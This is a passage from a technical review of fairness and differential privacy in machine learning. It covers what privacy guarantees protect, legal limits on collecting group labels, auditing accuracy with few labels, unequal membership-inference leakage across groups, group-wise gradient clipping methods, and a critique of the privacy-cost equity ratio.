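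The privacy calculation may also be flawed. The theorem uses a sampling rate of b/N for batches of b people, but the algorithm first picks one of the two groups with equal probability and then a person from that group. If women make up a third of the data, each woman's sampling rate is 1.5 times the assumed one. The stated ε may therefore be too low for the smaller group.

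## What the mitigations cost in privacy and who bears it

Even a correctly calculated ε can be misleading, because fairness methods differ in which facts about a person its guarantee covers. Two methods may both report ε = 1 even though one leaves a person's race unprotected and the other protects only race. The guarantee is also just an upper limit on leakage, and measurements suggest that more information often leaks about members of small groups than about members of large ones under the same ε.

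### What a stated ε covers

Suppose a bank trains a model on loan records, including Ana's. Her record contains her income and postcode (the features), whether she defaulted (the class label) and her race (the group label). An observer knows every other record and considers two possibilities about Ana equally likely. If a guarantee of ε = 1 covers the difference between them, and δ is negligible, seeing the model can raise the observer's confidence in the true possibility from 50% to at most 73%. If the guarantee does not cover the difference, it sets no limit on that confidence.

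| What ε covers | Examples | Limited to 73% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | DP-SGD, RaCO-DP | Whether Ana is in the data | – |
| The protected attribute | Jagielski and colleagues' basic guarantee, the Lagrangian dual method | Ana's race | Whether she is in the data, her income, whether she defaulted |
| Features and class label | ASC, Zhou and Bassily | Ana's income, whether she defaulted | Ana's race |

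Whole-record protection also covers Ana's race, but with a weaker guarantee. Changing her race in the data amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the limit rises to 88%.

Protecting only the attribute makes sense if the other facts are already public. Even then, the model might reveal Ana's postcode, which might suggest her race. The guarantee does not cover that kind of inference.

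ASC has the opposite weakness. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues compare datasets in which one record replaces another from the same group, so group sizes never change. If the bank published the exact sizes, an observer who knew everyone else's race could work out Ana's by subtraction.

The protection is weaker still when the class label helps to define the groups. In the Bank Account Fraud experiment, the four groups combine age with whether the application was fraudulent. Replacing a record with another from the same group never changes whether the application is fraudulent, so the guarantee does not protect that label.

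A complete ε also has to include the noisy counts that many of these methods use and any tuning on private data. The counts add little to ε, but tuning can double it or more.

### Why developers often lack group labels

A developer who trains by group has to keep a table of people's race or health. The model's ε does not protect this table, because it limits only what the finished model reveals. A breach or a dishonest employee could expose the table, and people who worry about this may refuse to provide the information.

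The law is another obstacle. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long restricted when lenders may ask applicants about characteristics such as race and sex. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the regulation's references to disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). A second rule narrowed the requirements for collecting data on small-business lending (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules*, 2026).

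Clipping everyone's gradients to the same length is a neutral practice with unequal effects, so US lenders now have less reason under this regulation to measure those effects. Intentional discrimination is still unlawful, and a method that changes predictions according to race or sex could violate that ban.

The change may not last. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

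The European Union has moved towards allowing wider use of sensitive data. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper describes it as a specific legal basis for using special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include race, health and religion, but not sex or age. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the wider legal basis among the changes that affect both companies that develop AI systems and those that use them.

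Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. They must show, among other things, that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. If global scaling or better tuning works about as well as clipping by group, a provider may struggle to show that training on people's race is strictly necessary, although using it to test the finished model would be easier to justify. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data, but people can still decline to provide it.

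### Checking the result with few labels

Even methods that train without group labels need some labels for testing. A developer can ask a separate sample of people for their group and use the answers only for testing. With 400 people from each of two groups and an accuracy of about 80%, the measured difference in accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,100 people per group.

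A developer can more precisely estimate the difference between groups in accuracy lost to private training by testing the private and non-private models on the same people, because only people whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If they make up 10% of each group, testing 400 people per group gives a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Testing each model on a different 400 people per group would give a margin of about 7.8 points.

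Accuracy is still hard to measure for small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people contains about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, so the group's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Asking for volunteers from that group would produce a larger sample, but the volunteers may differ from the members who don't come forward.

A trusted third party could hold the labels instead and publish noisy counts of the right and wrong predictions in each group. Each person affects only one count, so Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough for ε = 1. For a group of 400, the noise adds about 0.3 points of error to the measured accuracy, much less than the sampling error of 2 points. For a group of 20, it adds about 6 points.

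Running ten checks within the same total ε requires ten times as much noise in each check, which raises the added error for the group of 400 to about 3 points. If the people in the test sample were not in the training data, the checks do not add to the ε of the training run.

Randomised response removes the need for a trusted third party. Each person reports their true group with probability 73% and the other group otherwise, which gives ε = 1 for the label. With two equally large groups, the measured accuracy difference shrinks to 46% of its true size. The developer can correct for this but needs about 4.7 times as many people to get the same precision as with true labels. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the method is almost useless, because only about 5% of the people who report belonging to it actually do.

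### Unequal leakage under one ε

With an ε of 8, an attacker could guess correctly whether a record was in the training data up to 99.97% of the time. Real attacks are usually far less accurate, and their accuracy can differ between groups even when a single ε sets the same upper limit for everyone.

Chang and Shokri found in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness constraints can increase the privacy risk for some groups. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025), summarise the finding as showing that these constraints widen the differences in leakage between groups. A plausible reason is that a constraint makes the model fit a small group more closely, which gives each member more influence on the model.

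Later evidence is more mixed. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six real datasets and on one synthetic dataset. They split each dataset into four subgroups by protected attribute and outcome, and ran three kinds of membership attack. The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, but the fairness methods did not consistently make this worse. A method that enforces constraints during training reduced leakage from random forests but did poorly on decision trees and neural networks. Giving more weight to underrepresented subgroups often reduced their exposure slightly.

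Suleymanov and colleagues explain the effect of group size by approximating how much the model's score for a person changes when a developer removes that person from the training data. The change is proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the person's group. In a dataset of 950 majority and 50 minority examples, removing a minority member would therefore change that person's score 19 times as much as removing a majority member would change theirs. The approximation requires the groups to be fairly separate, for instance because they have very different features or depend on different parameters.

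Differential privacy reduced the success of most attacks to within 2 points of guessing, but it also sharply reduced accuracy for some subgroups. With private random forests on a bank marketing dataset, accuracy fell by 40 points for younger customers with the favourable outcome and by 35 points for older ones. It rose by 4 and 2 points for customers with the unfavourable outcome. The private forests seem to have moved towards predicting the more common outcome for everyone, and attacks can reveal little about a subgroup when the model has learned little about it. Suleymanov and colleagues report the same pattern for neural networks trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8.

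In the Compas criminal records, one underrepresented subgroup lost both accuracy and privacy. Its accuracy fell by up to 49 points at ε = 3 and 5. At ε = 5, attacks on that subgroup still did clearly better than guessing under every fairness method tested, while the other subgroups remained protected.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, measured leakage more directly by planting a test record. An auditor trains many models with the record and many without it, then tries to tell them apart by their loss on that record. If the auditor detects the record in a share t of the models that contain it, and wrongly in a share f of those that don't, the true ε must be at least

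$$\ln\frac{t-\delta}{f},$$

apart from sampling error.

The experiment used a coloured version of MNIST and trained the model to tell even digits from odd ones. Three-quarters of the even digits were red and three-quarters of the odd digits were blue, so blue even digits and red odd digits were the minorities. A planted minority record gave a lower bound on the privacy loss ε of 1.145, compared with 0.043 for a majority record. An observer who was initially 50% sure that a record was in the data could become about 76% sure for the minority record, but only 51% sure for the majority record.

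The direction of this result fits the other evidence, but its size is uncertain. The groups are defined by digit colour, and each figure comes from an audit of a single planted record. Modi and colleagues also used the same models to choose the detection rule and to evaluate it, a common shortcut that can exaggerate leakage. On ordinary MNIST at ε = 10, their estimates for a planted record ranged from 0.07 to 2.7 depending on the statistical method. A lower bound of 0.043 also doesn't prove that majority records are safe, because a better attack might reveal more leakage.

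The proposed defence can hurt a minority while reducing measured leakage. During training, it discards the examples that look most exposed, which leaves the formal ε unchanged. In the 75/25 data, it removed 3% to 4% of the minority examples and about 1% of the majority examples. When the minority colour made up only 0.5% of each class, it removed every minority example.

### Clipping for equal privacy risk

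Yang and colleagues tried to equalise exposure by changing the clipping bound for each group. Their method, DP-SGD-S, first clips every gradient to length 1 and computes a noisy average for the whole batch, g̃, and one for each group, g̃ₖ. Group k then gets the bound

$$C_k=C\,\min\!\left(\tau,\;\frac{\|\tilde g\|}{\|\tilde g_k\|}\right),$$

where C is the base bound and τ, usually 2, limits how far a group's bound can rise. A group whose average gradient is long gets a lower bound, because Yang and colleagues found that such groups leak more. The method needs group labels during training.

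DPSGD-F does nearly the opposite, since it raises the bound for groups whose gradients are often long. Take the earlier batch of 90 majority and 10 minority examples at a later stage, when the majority's gradients have shrunk to (0.1, 0) and the minority's are still (0, 10). Ignoring noise and using a base bound of 1, the two methods set these bounds:

| Method | Majority bound | Minority bound | Average clipped gradient |
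|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 1 | 1 | (0.09, 0.1) |
| DPSGD-F | 1 | 11 | (0.09, 1.0) |
| DP-SGD-S | 1.35 | 0.13 | (0.09, 0.013) |

DP-SGD-S reduces the minority's influence to about an eighth of what it has under DP-SGD, and DPSGD-F increases it tenfold. In this example, equalizing risk within a single step requires a smaller bound, while equalizing accuracy requires a larger one.

The conflict may be weaker over a whole training run. A group's gradients stay large partly because the model has not learned the group, so helping the model learn it could shrink them and reduce the group's exposure later. Suleymanov and colleagues suggest this is why giving more weight to underrepresented subgroups often lowered those subgroups' leakage.

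The experiments do not show a clear conflict either. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy differences between groups on five datasets at ε = 1 and ε = 10. DP-SGD-S widened the difference in six of the ten cases and narrowed it in the other four, mostly by less than the variation between runs. The largest change was on UTKFace, a set of face photographs grouped by ethnicity, where the difference grew from 6.0 to 7.4 points at ε = 10.

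To measure exposure, the experiment used 200 pairs of models and randomly assigned each record to the training data of one model in every pair. An attacker then guessed from a record's loss whether a model had been trained on it. The attacker's advantage is the share of correct detections minus the share of false ones. The table shows the difference in average advantage between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points.

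| Dataset | ε | Difference, DP-SGD | Difference, DP-SGD-S | Accuracy, DP-SGD (%) | Accuracy, DP-SGD-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5 | 92.6 |
| MNIST | 1 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| UTKFace | 10 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| UTKFace | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| Adult | 10 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Adult | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

DP-SGD-S reduced the difference in every case but one, though the differences were already small. On the two image datasets, lowering ε from 10 to 1 reduced the difference more than switching methods did, but it also lowered accuracy more.

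Part of the improvement may come from extra noise. As in DPSGD-F, the noise has to match the largest group bound, so with τ = 2 it can be twice as large as under DP-SGD with the base bound. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with DP-SGD at twice the clipping bound, which would have had the same extra noise. The group averages used to set the bounds are also very noisy. With noise of standard deviation 5 on each of 25,000 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 790, while the sum of 256 gradients of length 1 has a length of at most 256. In a large network, the group bounds may therefore depend mainly on noise.

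The absolute level of exposure is also hard to judge from these experiments. For each record, the attack uses the threshold that works best on the same 400 models used to measure its success. Even if a record leaked nothing, this would produce an apparent advantage of about 6.3 points on average. Yang and colleagues measured advantages of roughly 6.3 to 6.7 points on Adult at ε = 10, so nearly all of that could be an artefact. The bias affects all groups about equally, so comparing groups removes much of it.

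### Judging a privacy budget by its cost to each group

If exposure can't be equalised, a developer could instead compare it with what each group gets from the model. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, proposes this as a way to choose ε. People cannot control how much a model memorises about them, so Naidu argues that a group that involuntarily bears more exposure is owed more benefit. The criterion is the privacy-cost equity ratio,

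$$\mathrm{PCER}_g=\frac{R_g}{\max(h_g,\,0.001)},$$

where R_g is the share of group g that gets the positive prediction and h_g is the group's accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on test data. A large h_g means that the model fits the group's training examples much better than new ones, which helps an attacker recognise them. The system is equitable if the ratio is the same for every group.

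In one test, a model read online biographies and predicted whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Without differential privacy, it predicted "professor", the higher-status job, for 86% of men and 33% of women. Exposure (h) was 2.9 points for men and 4.5 for women, so the ratio of the "professor" rate to exposure was about 29 for men and 7.5 for women. A demographic parity check would have detected the gap in predictions but not the gap in exposure.

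Naidu presents compensation as one ethical position among several, and as a second-best option where equalising exposure is not feasible. The case for compensation is weaker if methods such as DP-SGD-S can make groups' exposure more equal. It is also debatable whether a more favourable prediction for some members of a group compensates others whose data leaked.

A more serious problem is that Naidu compares groups by subtracting one ratio from the other, and that difference grows when everyone's exposure falls. If better privacy cut h to a tenth for both men and women in the biography test and left the predictions unchanged, the ratios would rise to about 290 and 75. The difference would be ten times as large, although everyone would be safer and the groups' relative positions would be the same. In the experiment, the difference rose from 22 without privacy to between 209 and 349 at ε values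 from 0.5 to 10. On Adult with race as the protected attribute, the criterion favoured training without privacy. Dividing one group's ratio by the other's would avoid this problem.

The criterion also gives strange results when the positive prediction is harmful. On Compas, R is the share of people predicted to reoffend, so equal ratios would require a group with twice the exposure to be predicted to reoffend at twice the rate. Naidu reports that African Americans in this dataset are doubly disadvantaged, with more exposure and worse predictions. But at ε = 5, h was the same 0.65 points for them as for everyone else, so the difference in the ratios came mainly from the predictions.

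At very small ε, the model learns so little that h is mostly random variation. On Compas at ε = 0.1, the ratio was higher for African Americans in 28 of 50 runs, about what chance would produce. If h falls below 0.001 for both groups, the criterion reduces to the difference in positive predictions multiplied by 1,000.

The quantity h takes little compute but is a limited measure of exposure. Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, it correlated strongly with the success of a simple membership attack, and both showed the same direction of disparity in 32 of 36 settings. But the attack did only slightly better than guessing, and Naidu acknowledges that stronger attacks could find leakage that h does not bound.

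The audit also weakens privacy, because Naidu's procedure publishes each group's exact accuracy on the training data, which the ε of the training run does not cover. Adding noise would fix this, but h is often so small that the noise would matter. In a group of 1,000 training records, an h of 0.6 points corresponds to six correct predictions, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 predictions would typically change that by about a quarter. In a group of 100, the noise would be larger than h itself.
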